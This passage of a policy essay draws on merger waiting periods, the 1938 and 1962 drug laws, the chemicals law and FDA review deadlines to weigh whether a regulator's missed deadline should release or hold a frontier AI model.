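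The agencies need enough information in the first filing to decide which deals require a second-stage review. In February 2025, they introduced a longer form that asked for more about the companies' ownership and the markets where they compete. A federal court struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting a nearly 50-year-old form that they consider inadequate for modern mergers.

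### The surge of 2021

American companies reported 57 transactions in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and 575 in November 2021. The annual total rose from 1,637 in the 2020 fiscal year to 3,520 in 2021, then fell to 3,152 in 2022 and 1,805 in 2023. The statutory deadline stayed at 30 days throughout.

On 4 February 2021, the agencies stopped granting early termination. They cited the "unprecedented volume" of filings and the change of administration, according to Covington's *Early Termination of HSR Waiting Periods Temporarily Suspended* (2021). In the previous five fiscal years, they had granted about 77 percent of requests. In the 2022 fiscal year, they granted 5 out of 1,345. At the old rate they would have granted about 1,000, so the companies behind those deals probably waited longer than usual.

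The agencies had announced the suspension of early termination as "temporary" and "brief", but it lasted four years, continuing long after filings had returned to normal. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) dates the end to February 2025 and puts the share of requests granted in that fiscal year at 29 percent, though the year includes several months before the practice resumed. The suspension presumably saved staff some work, but it meant a longer wait for companies whose deals raised no concerns, and they had little power to object. An AI agency under pressure could likewise suspend a fast track for low-risk models, so a law that creates a fast track should probably also limit how long the agency may suspend it.

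Second requests, which open a full investigation, didn't keep pace with filings. The agencies issued 48 in the 2020 fiscal year, 66 in 2021 and 47 in 2022. Between 2016 and 2020, about 2.8 percent of eligible deals received one. At that rate, the agencies would have issued about 94 in 2021 and 83 in 2022, some 60 more in total than they did.

Some of that gap may exist because the boom brought in a larger share of harmless deals, and the totals don't distinguish this from a shortage of staff. But the FTC admitted in August 2021 that it could not fully investigate some deals in the time allowed.

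The queueing model in the previous section treated overload as a growing line of unfinished reviews. Release by default prevented that backlog, because every deal without a second request left review after 30 days. There were few visible delays beyond the loss of early termination. Instead, each deal received less scrutiny, which is much harder for anyone outside the agency to notice.

### Letters to companies whose time was up

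If FTC staff had not finished investigating a deal when the waiting period ended, the agency sent the companies a form letter. In it, the FTC warned that its investigation remained open, that it might later find the deal unlawful, and that the companies would be closing at their own risk. The law already allowed the FTC to keep investigating and to challenge a deal after closing, and the letters did not extend the waiting period.

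Bloomberg sued for the letters under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 204 of them, sent between June 2021 and July 2022. Its findings appear in The Day's *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions*. Each letter went to one company, and most deals involve a buyer and a seller who both file, so the letters probably covered about 100 deals. The FTC revealed the company names in only four of the letters. In March 2022, Pfizer received a letter about its $6.7 billion purchase of Arena Pharmaceuticals, and two days later it announced that the deal had closed. Thermo Fisher, Baxter and the data company Clarivate also closed their deals soon after their letters arrived.

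By April 2024, the FTC had not tried to break up any deal whose parties had received a letter. Clarivate said it had heard nothing more from the agency. In a letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, the House Judiciary Committee (2024) reported that career staff had told its investigators that the agency did not continue investigating after it sent the letters. The two Republican chairmen who signed the committee's letter were political opponents of Khan, so their account deserves some caution. But it fits a 2022 complaint by Noah Phillips, then an FTC commissioner, that the agency had sent some letters before staff had begun to investigate. An FTC spokesman defended the letters as a reminder that the agency would keep watching for anticompetitive conduct after a deal closed, but he didn't point to a case that had resulted from one.

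Wilson thought the letters broke a bargain. Congress had required companies to disclose their plans and wait, and in return they could expect the government to leave them alone once the wait was over. She argued that open-ended investigations would remove that certainty and discourage good deals along with bad ones. In her view, an agency that needed more people or different rules should ask Congress for them.

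She also doubted that volume was the whole explanation. The agencies had received an average of 359 reportable deals a month between 1996 and 2000, against 273 in the year before her statement. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because until 2001 a far lower reporting threshold caught many small deals, and because monthly filings later climbed well past both figures. Her observation that the DOJ seemed to be finishing on time is a stronger point. But the DOJ issued 25, 23 and 22 second requests in the three fiscal years from 2020, so it handled the surge by keeping the number of full investigations about the same while the number of deals nearly doubled.

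Other lawyers thought the letters hardly mattered. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq (2022) advised companies to close as they always had, because once the waiting period ends "all the Commission's leverage goes away". The agency can no longer forbid the closing, and it needs a new legal order to obtain documents. Proskauer's *New FTC Leadership Continues to Flex Their Muscles* counts one reportable deal that the FTC had challenged after letting the waiting period expire, out of about 60,000 filings in 40 years. All four known deals closed, which fits this view, but they don't show whether Wilson was right about the deals that companies abandoned or never proposed.

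US agencies sometimes challenge a merger after the waiting period has ended. The DOJ sued the manufacturer Parker-Hannifin in 2017, seven months after it bought Clarcor, a rival maker of aviation fuel filters, although the waiting period had ended without a second request. Parker-Hannifin sold the overlapping business. In 2020, the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025. The successful challenge came within months and concerned one product line, while the unsuccessful one sought to separate businesses that had been together for years, but the two cases also involved different legal claims.

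### What carries over to AI reviews

The error-cost case for releasing a model that can be recalled assumes that the agency keeps reviewing it after release. The FTC had the legal power to keep investigating mergers after the deadline, and its letters told companies that it was doing so. As far as anyone outside the agency can tell, it seldom did, probably because new filings with 30-day deadlines kept arriving and the old ones no longer had a deadline.

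An AI agency would also be tempted to drop reviews once they were overdue. A law that allows release by default when the regulator misses its deadline could counter this with a second deadline for finishing the evaluation, a separate team to do it, and a duty to publish the result. Without such measures, legislators should assume that many overdue reviews will stop.

Mergers and model releases also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Peter Rodino, one of the congressmen behind the 1976 act, compared breaking up a completed merger to trying "to unscramble an omelet". The FTC and DOJ recall that before the act, courts often refused to order a break-up even when the government had shown that a merger was illegal. That history persuaded Congress to add a standstill to a system that had relied on suing afterwards. Yet a court can still order a merged company to divest factories, brands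 and staff, and most of the harm in the meantime is higher prices. Nobody can reverse the publication of model weights in a comparable way. If the difficulty of undoing mergers justified making companies wait, the case for a standstill before the release of weights is stronger. The case is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because withdrawing it is usually easier than reversing a merger.

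The narrow second stage may be harder to copy. Merger staff can clear 98 percent of filings within weeks because market shares and company documents usually reveal whether two firms compete. A developer's paperwork may not reveal a dangerous capability, and finding one can require the slowest tests. A larger share of AI filings probably warrants a full review, too. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations catches few models, many of them among the most capable yet built, and an agency might reasonably want to evaluate most of them in full. Sorting would help more with repeat filings. If a developer has only lightly modified a model that passed its evaluation two months earlier, the agency could end the wait early.

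Companies sign timing agreements, in which they agree to wait longer, because the agency can otherwise ask a court for an injunction. CAISI would not have that power under OpenAI's proposal, so a developer would lose little by refusing it another month. Developers might still agree to protect their reputation, or because they expect to submit another model soon. An agency would have more bargaining power if it could ask a court for a short hold.

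Delay also hurts AI developers more than merging companies. Companies tolerate year-long merger investigations partly because a deal that makes commercial sense now will often still make sense a year later. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than that. If the second stage of a model's review lasted as long as the American merger average for 2025, many models would be released only after their successors were ready, so for the developer the delay would amount to a refusal.

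## Before and after: drug and chemical laws that changed their default

Merger law has kept release by default for half a century. Two other American laws started with the same rule and dropped it, for new drugs in 1962 and for new industrial chemicals in 2016. Comparing the years before and after each change gives some idea of a default's effects. But neither comparison has a proper control group, and Congress rewrote several other rules at the same time.

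### Drugs that took effect on the 60th day

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, posted online by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application for it was "effective". The company had to file its safety tests, the drug's composition, a description of the manufacturing process and the proposed label. Unless officials acted first, the application became effective on the 60th day after filing, without anyone having to approve it.

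The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could postpone that date by writing to the company, but only up to 180 days after filing. To refuse the application, it had to notify the company, offer a hearing and make a formal finding, which the company could challenge in court. One permitted finding was that the agency had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. The law therefore put the burden of proof on the company, but the agency still had to act to block a drug.

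If the agency let day 60 pass, it could suspend the drug later only after another notice and another chance for a hearing. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs at the FDA from 1960, recalled at least one drug that reached the market because the deadline passed, though her recollection doesn't show how often this happened.

### How Kelsey kept the clock from running out

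In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied for American approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. West Germans were taking a million doses a day, and the company regarded approval as a formality, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

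Kelsey, the chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama, who worked in separate departments, reviewed the application and found it "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). On 10 November, just as the 60 days ran out, Kelsey wrote to the company that the animal and human studies were incomplete and that nobody had looked at long-term safety. Her letter declared the application incomplete, which gave the FDA another 60 days. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* stresses that the letter neither approved nor rejected the drug.

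Kelsey kept asking for evidence, and the review clock restarted several times, according to the historian John Swann in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). In December 1960, a British medical journal published reports of painful nerve inflammation in people taking thalidomide. A company executive kept pressing Kelsey with calls, letters and visits. By November 1961, evidence of severe birth defects had forced thalidomide off the German market, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application four months later, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

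Declaring the file incomplete let Kelsey wait without having to prove anything. The power to postpone would not have been enough, because it would have run out in about mid-March 1961, eight months before the German withdrawal. The FDA would then have had to refuse the drug formally, and perhaps defend the refusal in court, when the known side effect was nerve damage and nobody had yet established the danger to unborn children.

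Kelsey's power to stop the clock let her hold a drug that would otherwise have been released by default, and in this case it prevented a disaster. But it worked only because somebody read the file and wrote to the company before each deadline. Thalidomide was the second application Kelsey had received, so she had no backlog. A reviewer with 20 open files could more easily have missed a deadline.

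Warsh (2018) objects to the popular story of one woman standing alone against a drug company, and follows the political scientist Daniel Carpenter in stressing that Kelsey belonged to a team applying new professional standards. On this account, the outcome owed less to luck. But high standards have no effect on an application that staff do not reach by day 60.

The 1938 law also exempted drugs intended for investigation by qualified experts from the standstill, with no waiting period and no limit on how many experts could take part. While its application was pending, Richardson-Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, and some American children were born with injuries caused by the drug. An AI law that exempts "trusted testers" from its standstill could leave the same gap unless it limits how many testers a developer may have and what they may do.

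### What Congress changed in 1962

The thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962, and Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* that October. Until then, an application had to be effective before a company could sell the drug. The amendments changed the default with only a few words, requiring instead that "an approval of an application" be effective, and officials had to issue an order granting that approval. The requirement is still in force, as Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016) shows.

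The amendments gave the FDA 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing on whether to approve it. Congress also set deadlines for the hearing and the final order. It set no consequence for missing the 180-day deadline, so a drug stayed off the market while its review was overdue.

Congress also had to decide what to do about drugs already on sale. Under a transition rule in govinfo's compilation of the law, applications that were effective the day before the amendments became law counted as approved. A drug that had reached the market because nobody acted by day 60 therefore got the same status as one that reviewers had studied closely. Legislators who switched the default for AI models would also have to decide how to treat models already released.

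The amendments also made recalls faster. If the head of the department found an imminent hazard to public health, he could suspend an approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Congress still chose to keep new drugs off the market until they were approved, although faster recalls weaken the case for doing so. Thalidomide shows why both might be needed, since withdrawing the drug prevented new injuries but could not reverse those it had already caused.

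### The "drug lag"

Within a decade, critics were complaining that the new law kept useful medicines from American patients. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and popularized the term *drug lag*. In the classes he studied, nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States.

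The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the amendments. He found little evidence that most of the missing drugs would have been useless. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients equaled a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

Defenders of the law replied that drug introductions had peaked in the late 1950s and were falling before Congress acted. Innovation had also slowed in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to account for this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that American regulation contributed to the decline. But Britain also set up a drug safety committee after thalidomide,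 so it was an imperfect control.

Drug counts are also a poor measure of patients' health. Advocates of faster approval often cited practolol, a heart drug that doctors could prescribe in Britain but not in the United States. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, after doctors found that it could damage the eyes and abdominal lining.

The drug-lag studies measured the effect of the whole 1962 law, which is their main weakness as evidence about defaults. Besides changing the default, the law required companies to show that their drugs worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and tightened the rules for human trials. Longer trials delay a drug before the review clock starts, so a country could have a drug lag under either default.

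The default probably mattered more once an application reached the FDA. By the 1980s, the agency typically took more than two years to approve a new drug, despite the 180-day deadline. The 1962 rule let a review last that long without officials doing anything, whereas under the 1938 rule they would have had to keep finding the file incomplete. Congress left this arrangement largely alone until 1992, when it let the FDA charge companies user fees in return for commitments on review times.

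### Chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applied a similar rule to industrial chemicals. A company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical and could start production 90 days later unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), EPA estimated that it made formal determinations on only about 20 percent of notices under that rule, and companies could go ahead without one on the rest.

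In 2016, Congress reversed the default. A company may now make a new chemical only after EPA has made a finding about its risk and taken any action the finding requires. The deadline is still 90 days, and EPA may extend it by up to 90 more for good cause.

GAO measured how long the reviews took. The table covers the five full calendar years in GAO's data. It includes a small group of notices about microbes, such as engineered bacteria, that companies want to use commercially.

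| Year completed | Chemical reviews completed | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days | Microbe reviews finished within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 97% |

Over these years and the first months of 2022, EPA finished roughly 8 percent of its chemical reviews within 90 days. A tenth of the notices it received in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

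EPA finished about 85 percent of microbe reviews on time, even though they had the same default and 90-day limit as chemical reviews. A hold-by-default rule therefore doesn't by itself make an agency late. There were only 116 microbe reviews in the five years, against 1,143 for chemicals, but the comparison can't show how much the smaller workload helped, because microbe reviews also followed a separate process and may have been easier.

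Hardly any chemical failed its review. Of the 1,163 reviews EPA completed between 2017 and May 2022, it allowed sale without restrictions in 504 and with restrictions in 646. In the other 13, the company had to produce more data before it could sell the chemical. EPA banned none outright. Companies withdrew another 380 notices, including some for microbes and new uses of chemicals, and some companies may have done so because they expected a refusal.

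The hold, then, mostly led to conditions, such as limits on how much of a chemical a company could make. More than half of the chemicals received them. If those conditions were necessary, the old rule probably let many risky chemicals through without them. If EPA was being overcautious, companies waited months or years for restrictions that did little good. The totals fit either explanation, because nobody knows how much harm the restrictions prevented.

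The duty to make a finding also gives outsiders a decision to challenge. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two campaign groups asked a federal appeals court in August 2026 to review EPA's approval of two chemicals used to make semiconductors. When a chemical reached the market because 90 days had passed, such groups had no approval to challenge.

### A refund that rarely falls due

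Congress added a penalty for missed deadlines in 2016. If EPA has made no finding when the review period ends, it must refund the company's fee, unless it certifies that the company caused the delay. The fee for a standard notice has been $37,000 since 2024. EPA must still finish the review, and the company must wait until it does.

EPA rarely reaches that point, because its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day clock. EPA told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all of the overdue cases and so did not think it had missed those deadlines. It found 22 exceptions, which it blamed on data-entry errors. The table above therefore shows how long companies waited rather than how often EPA missed a legal deadline.

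Companies have good reason to agree to a suspension. If EPA must decide on day 90 without enough information, the law requires it to restrict the chemical until it has more. Companies may prefer to wait another month, just as merging companies prefer a timing agreement to a lawsuit. EPA and the companies therefore routinely agree to ignore the formal deadline. EPA can also officially extend a review if it publishes its reasons, but it has done so only once since 2016, after a government shutdown.

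The 90-day review period also does not begin until EPA has checked a notice and found it complete, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025).

Even if refunds were common, they would be a weak incentive. Fees covered only about 13 percent of the program's estimated costs, and EPA called that estimate "artificially low". When the agency returns a fee, no official loses pay, but the agency has less money for reviewers. An AI law that copied the refund should at least fund it from outside the evaluation budget. It would also need to limit voluntary suspensions, or the penalty would have little effect.

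### Why the reviews run late

EPA blamed a staff shortage. The office that reviews new and existing chemicals had about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in the 2022 fiscal year, when it estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022, the new chemicals division had two human health risk specialists. An earlier reorganization had moved about 15 percent of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to work on existing ones, which had their own deadlines.

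GAO partly blamed EPA's poor workforce planning, while EPA replied that Congress had not funded the extra work. Companies also contributed to the delays by supplying information late, which often forced EPA to redo a risk assessment, sometimes more than once. Kyla Bennett of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, told Chemical Processing (*Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*) that the agency had only 36 scientists for the work and that companies gave them poor information.

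This record is a partial test of the idea that companies will lobby for more reviewers when delay keeps their own products off the market. The chemical industry had that incentive from 2016, yet the program's funding stayed roughly level for six years while its workload rose sharply. Holding products by default may have made companies want a faster agency, but it did not produce one. Much of their lobbying has since gone into changing the law.

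Delays hurt companies. When GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, 16 reported delays, 11 said the process had harmed relations with customers and 10 said it had cost them money. Six said it gave an advantage to older chemicals already on the market. That advantage also matters for safety, because industry groups argue that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace. Holding back an AI model would raise the same concern if it were safer than the one people used in the meantime.

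Some companies may have stopped applying. JD Supra's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* reports testimony that EPA received 593 notices in 2015 and 154 in 2025. This decline resembles the drug lag, and it has similar problems as evidence that delays deter companies. Fees rose several times over, and companies may have hurried to file before the stricter law took effect. The steepest fall came in the first full fiscal year under the new rules, before a long record of delays could have deterred anyone.

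As of 28 May 2026, 453 new chemicals were awaiting decisions, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page run by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. Of these, 416 had waited more than 90 days, including 307 that had waited more than a year. The association counts time from filing, so it treats suspended reviews as overdue.

EPA completed 135 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 165 the year before, and the backlog grew by 19, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The backlog grew even though EPA received only about a quarter as many notices as a decade earlier. At the 2025 pace, clearing 453 cases would take more than three years even if no company filed another notice.

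### Attempts to speed up the reviews

EPA can clear a backlog when it assigns staff to it. In spring 2025, it assigned a dedicated team to 79 overdue requests for low-volume exemptions, a shorter review for chemicals made in small quantities. According to EPA, the team completed every risk assessment in two months, and 80 percent of the requests received final decisions. Lynn Dekleva, a senior EPA official, planned to apply the lessons to full reviews, Rizzuto reported in *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. But by mid-2026, EPA had reduced the main backlog only slightly, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

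In January 2026, House Republicans released a draft bill that would change the law to make it harder for EPA to ask for more review time, according to *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026). The bill would also speed up approval of chemicals already cleared in certain other countries, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Republicans Want to Make It Easier for Companies to Use New Chemicals*.

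The bill would also narrow the review. EPA must currently consider any use of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would have it consider a foreseeable use only if that use is more likely than not to occur. An AI law could similarly limit evaluators to testing for likely misuse. Reviews would finish sooner, but they would miss the unlikely, very harmful uses that are a main reason for evaluating frontier models.

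A Senate draft bill from February 2026 would set different review periods for different chemicals. A senator explained at a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) that familiar chemicals with good data would move quickly, while new or riskier ones would get closer scrutiny. The draft would also renew for 20 years EPA's power to charge fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Bergeson (2026) reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that a stopgap spending law extended that power, which had been due to expire on 30 September 2026.

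The drafts' prospects are uncertain. *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Critics of the House draft had already warned that it would make harmful chemicals harder to identify.

### Drug trials that start after 30 days

The FDA still uses release by default when a company wants to test a new drug on people for the first time. The company sends the agency its animal data and trial plan, and may begin the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a *clinical hold*, an order to delay or stop the trial. The FDA can impose a hold at any time if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. If the company asks in writing for the hold to end, the agency must answer within 30 days and give its reasons.

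The 1962 amendments prepared the way for this system by closing much of the loophole Richardson-Merrell had used. They let the FDA require animal tests before human ones, written commitments from the doctors running a trial, and records of the results. They also required doctors to obtain patients' consent in most cases. Congress wrote the 30-day rule into the statute in 1997.

The error-cost formula suggests why it can make sense for one agency to let an untested drug be given to volunteers by default while keeping a tested one off the market. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a 60-day delay costs $60 million at either stage, and value each serious injury at $10 million. A dangerous drug would injure all 30 volunteers if the trial ran to the end, but doctors would stop it after the first three injuries, limiting the harm to $30 million. Holding the trial is therefore worthwhile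 only if the chance that the drug is dangerous is above 67 percent.

Now suppose a million patients would take the drug once it was on sale. It would injure 1 percent of them, and a recall would prevent half of those injuries. The remaining harm is $50 billion, and the break-even chance falls to about 0.12 percent because far more people are exposed to the same drug and the injuries are harder to stop in time.

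A trial also produces evidence that the agency can't get by studying the file for longer. By the time a company applies to sell the drug, that evidence exists, and a delay gives reviewers time to examine it. Even when the FDA's silence allows a trial to proceed, an ethics board must approve the trial, and the company will need the FDA's formal approval before it can sell the drug.

Small trials can still cause serious harm. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an antibody called TGN1412 in its first human trial. The British regulator had expressly authorized the trial, so requiring approval did not prevent the injuries, but the small number of volunteers limited how many people were hurt.

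An AI law could combine the two defaults in the same way. A developer might be allowed to give a flagged model to a few hundred vetted users after 30 days unless the agency objected, but need approval to sell it widely or publish its weights. The agency would learn from the limited release while it finished its evaluation. The comparison with drug trials is weakest on who bears the risk, because an experimental drug mostly endangers volunteers who have agreed to take it, while one tester who misuses a model or leaks its weights can harm people who have not consented to the risk.

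## Statistical studies: how deadlines affected drug reviews

In 1992, Congress gave the FDA more money and target dates for drug reviews, but kept the 1962 rule that a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the review is late. The effects of those targets are unusually easy to study because the FDA records when it approves each drug and which drugs later prove dangerous. Researchers who have used these records disagree about whether deadlines make reviews worse.

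### The user-fee bargain

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a target date. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, recall that critics had complained more about how slowly the FDA approved drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Drug companies and organized groups of patients both wanted faster decisions.

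When the FDA misses a target, the drug still can't be sold without approval, but the agency's budget is at risk. Congress must renew the program every five years, and Carpenter and colleagues write that missed targets could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars for staff. That is a much stronger threat than the refund EPA owes on a late chemical review, which involves a single fee.

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year lists the current targets. For an entirely new drug, the review clock starts 60 days after the application arrives, by which time the FDA has decided whether the file is complete enough to review. The agency then aims to act within 10 months, or within 6 months for a *priority* drug, one that would be a significant improvement on existing treatments. The company therefore waits about 12 months in all, or 8 months for a priority drug. The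 FDA meets its goal if it acts on time in 90 percent of cases.

The FDA usually exceeds its target for on-time reviews. Among new drugs and biological products filed in the 2024 fiscal year, it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones, with four more not yet due. The FDA can act on time without approving a drug by sending the company a *complete response*, a letter listing the problems that prevent approval. According to preliminary figures, 76 percent of that year's priority applications and 68 percent of the standard ones won approval in their first round of review.

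The targets don't cover some of the FDA's work, including monitoring drugs already on sale. Gersen and O'Connell's warning that deadlines draw staff away from other work therefore applies here, though the performance figures can't show whether this has happened.

### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of the FDA's approvals of 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved. They adjusted for staff numbers and for differences among the 50 largest companies.

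Once priority drugs had a six-month target, the estimated chance of approval rose about eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, then fell to about one-twelfth of that level by the eighth. No such peak existed before 1992. Standard drugs had a 12-month target at first, and their approvals peaked in the 12th month. After the target changed to 10 months in 1997, approvals in the 10th month became much more common.

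That shift is good evidence that the deadline affected when officials made their decisions. If the peak had only reflected how long a thorough review takes, it should not have moved when the target did. The estimates also show smaller peaks about three months after each target. These probably come from a rule that gives the FDA three more months when a company submits major new data late in a review.

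Two things could explain why approvals fall after the deadline. Officials have less reason to hurry once a drug is late, because it no longer counts towards the annual goal. Many of the drugs still waiting may also have received a complete response, in which case the company needs months to fix its application. If neglect is part of the cause, it resembles what happened to mergers after the FTC's waiting period ended.

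### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs approved since the user-fee program began. About 14 percent of the last-minute drugs were withdrawn from the market or given a new *black-box warning*, compared with 3 percent of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A black-box warning is the most prominent safety warning on an American drug label.

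The 2012 study used better statistical controls and covered a longer period. Carpenter and colleagues compared new drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time, using a sample of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They controlled for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of application.

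Their results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the event was equally likely in both groups of drugs. The ranges in the table are calculated from their reported standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio for last-minute approvals | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
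| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12 percent of last-minute approvals were withdrawn if 2 percent of other drugs were. Last-minute approvals also drew about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The result for dosage forms could easily be due to chance, and the range for withdrawals is so wide that the effect could be moderate or very large.

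Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the label's wording and consult outside experts. The label tells doctors which patients should avoid a drug, so a rushed label can cause harm even if approving the drug was right. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors also saw a "rush to finalize drug labels".

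The records on outside advice only partly fit this account. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among drugs reviewed under the deadlines, last-minute approvals seemed less likely to have gone before a committee than other approvals, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

### The dispute over the data

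In 2008, the FDA said it could not reproduce the study's results. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That is hard to reconcile with the study, which counted fewer than a third of the drugs in the last-minute group. The two sides probably disagreed about which deadline applied to some drugs.

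Carpenter released the data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that the team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. In the revised figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved at the last minute had a serious safety problem, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others, KFF Health News reported. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 3.4, down from about 5 in the original version.

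The correction did not change the basic finding, but it showed that the finding depended on few cases. The percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs with problems in the last-minute group and 11 in the other. If four of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11 percent and 7 percent, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The FDA disputed the larger study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that it omitted obvious alternative explanations and used data with clear errors. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had contested the 2008 study, so the critics had an interest in the outcome. But Carpenter's team also had a published finding to defend, and neither side's affiliations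 settle how a particular drug should be classified.

### Were these drugs harder cases?

Even with perfect data, a drug's approval date might depend more on the drug than on the deadline. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, but they take longer over one with a worrying side effect and decide near the deadline. That drug may cause more harm later because it was riskier all along. Researchers call this a *selection problem*.

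Selection alone could produce rates close to the revised 2008 figures, even if the deadline did no harm. In an invented example, 60 of 300 drugs are hard cases with a 20 percent chance of a serious safety problem, and the other 240 have a 4 percent chance. If 50 hard cases and 40 easy ones are approved in the last two months before the deadline, about 13 percent of that group will later have problems, against 5 percent of the rest.

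The example assumes that five-sixths of the hard cases are approved within two months, which is probably too many. Some hard cases run past the deadline, and the studies count them among the drugs approved at other times. If difficulty alone explained the results, these late approvals should also have a bad record. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it would help test this, although the later group would also have benefited from more review.

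To deal with selection, Carpenter and colleagues controlled for disease, novelty and priority status, which accounts for some obvious differences between drugs. But the 337 drugs treated 137 conditions, an average of only two or three drugs per condition. Carpenter's team also paired drugs approved just before the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Pairing makes the result depend less on the choice of statistical model, but it can't balance anything missing from the records, such as a reviewer's private doubts about a trial. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't eliminate such hidden differences.

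They addressed the problem more directly by comparing last-minute approvals with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same point in a review before 1992, when no deadline fell there. If drugs that take about a year to review are riskier regardless of deadlines, the older ones should have had a similarly bad record. They did not, which supports the view that the deadline mattered. However, KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the average review time in 1991 as 33 months. A drug approved within a year under the old system was therefore reviewed unusually fast, and may have been an easier case than most.

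The 1997 change of target offers a better test, which the main results don't use. Researchers could check whether the excess of safety problems moved from the 12th month to the 10th, as the approvals did. The target doesn't affect how hard a drug is to review, so a matching shift would be hard to explain by selection. But the result might not be clear, because there were so few withdrawals on either side of 1997.

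There is therefore strong evidence that deadlines affect when officials make decisions. Some evidence also suggests that deadlines make approved drugs less safe, but it depends on a few dozen disputed cases.

### Was faster access worth the harm?

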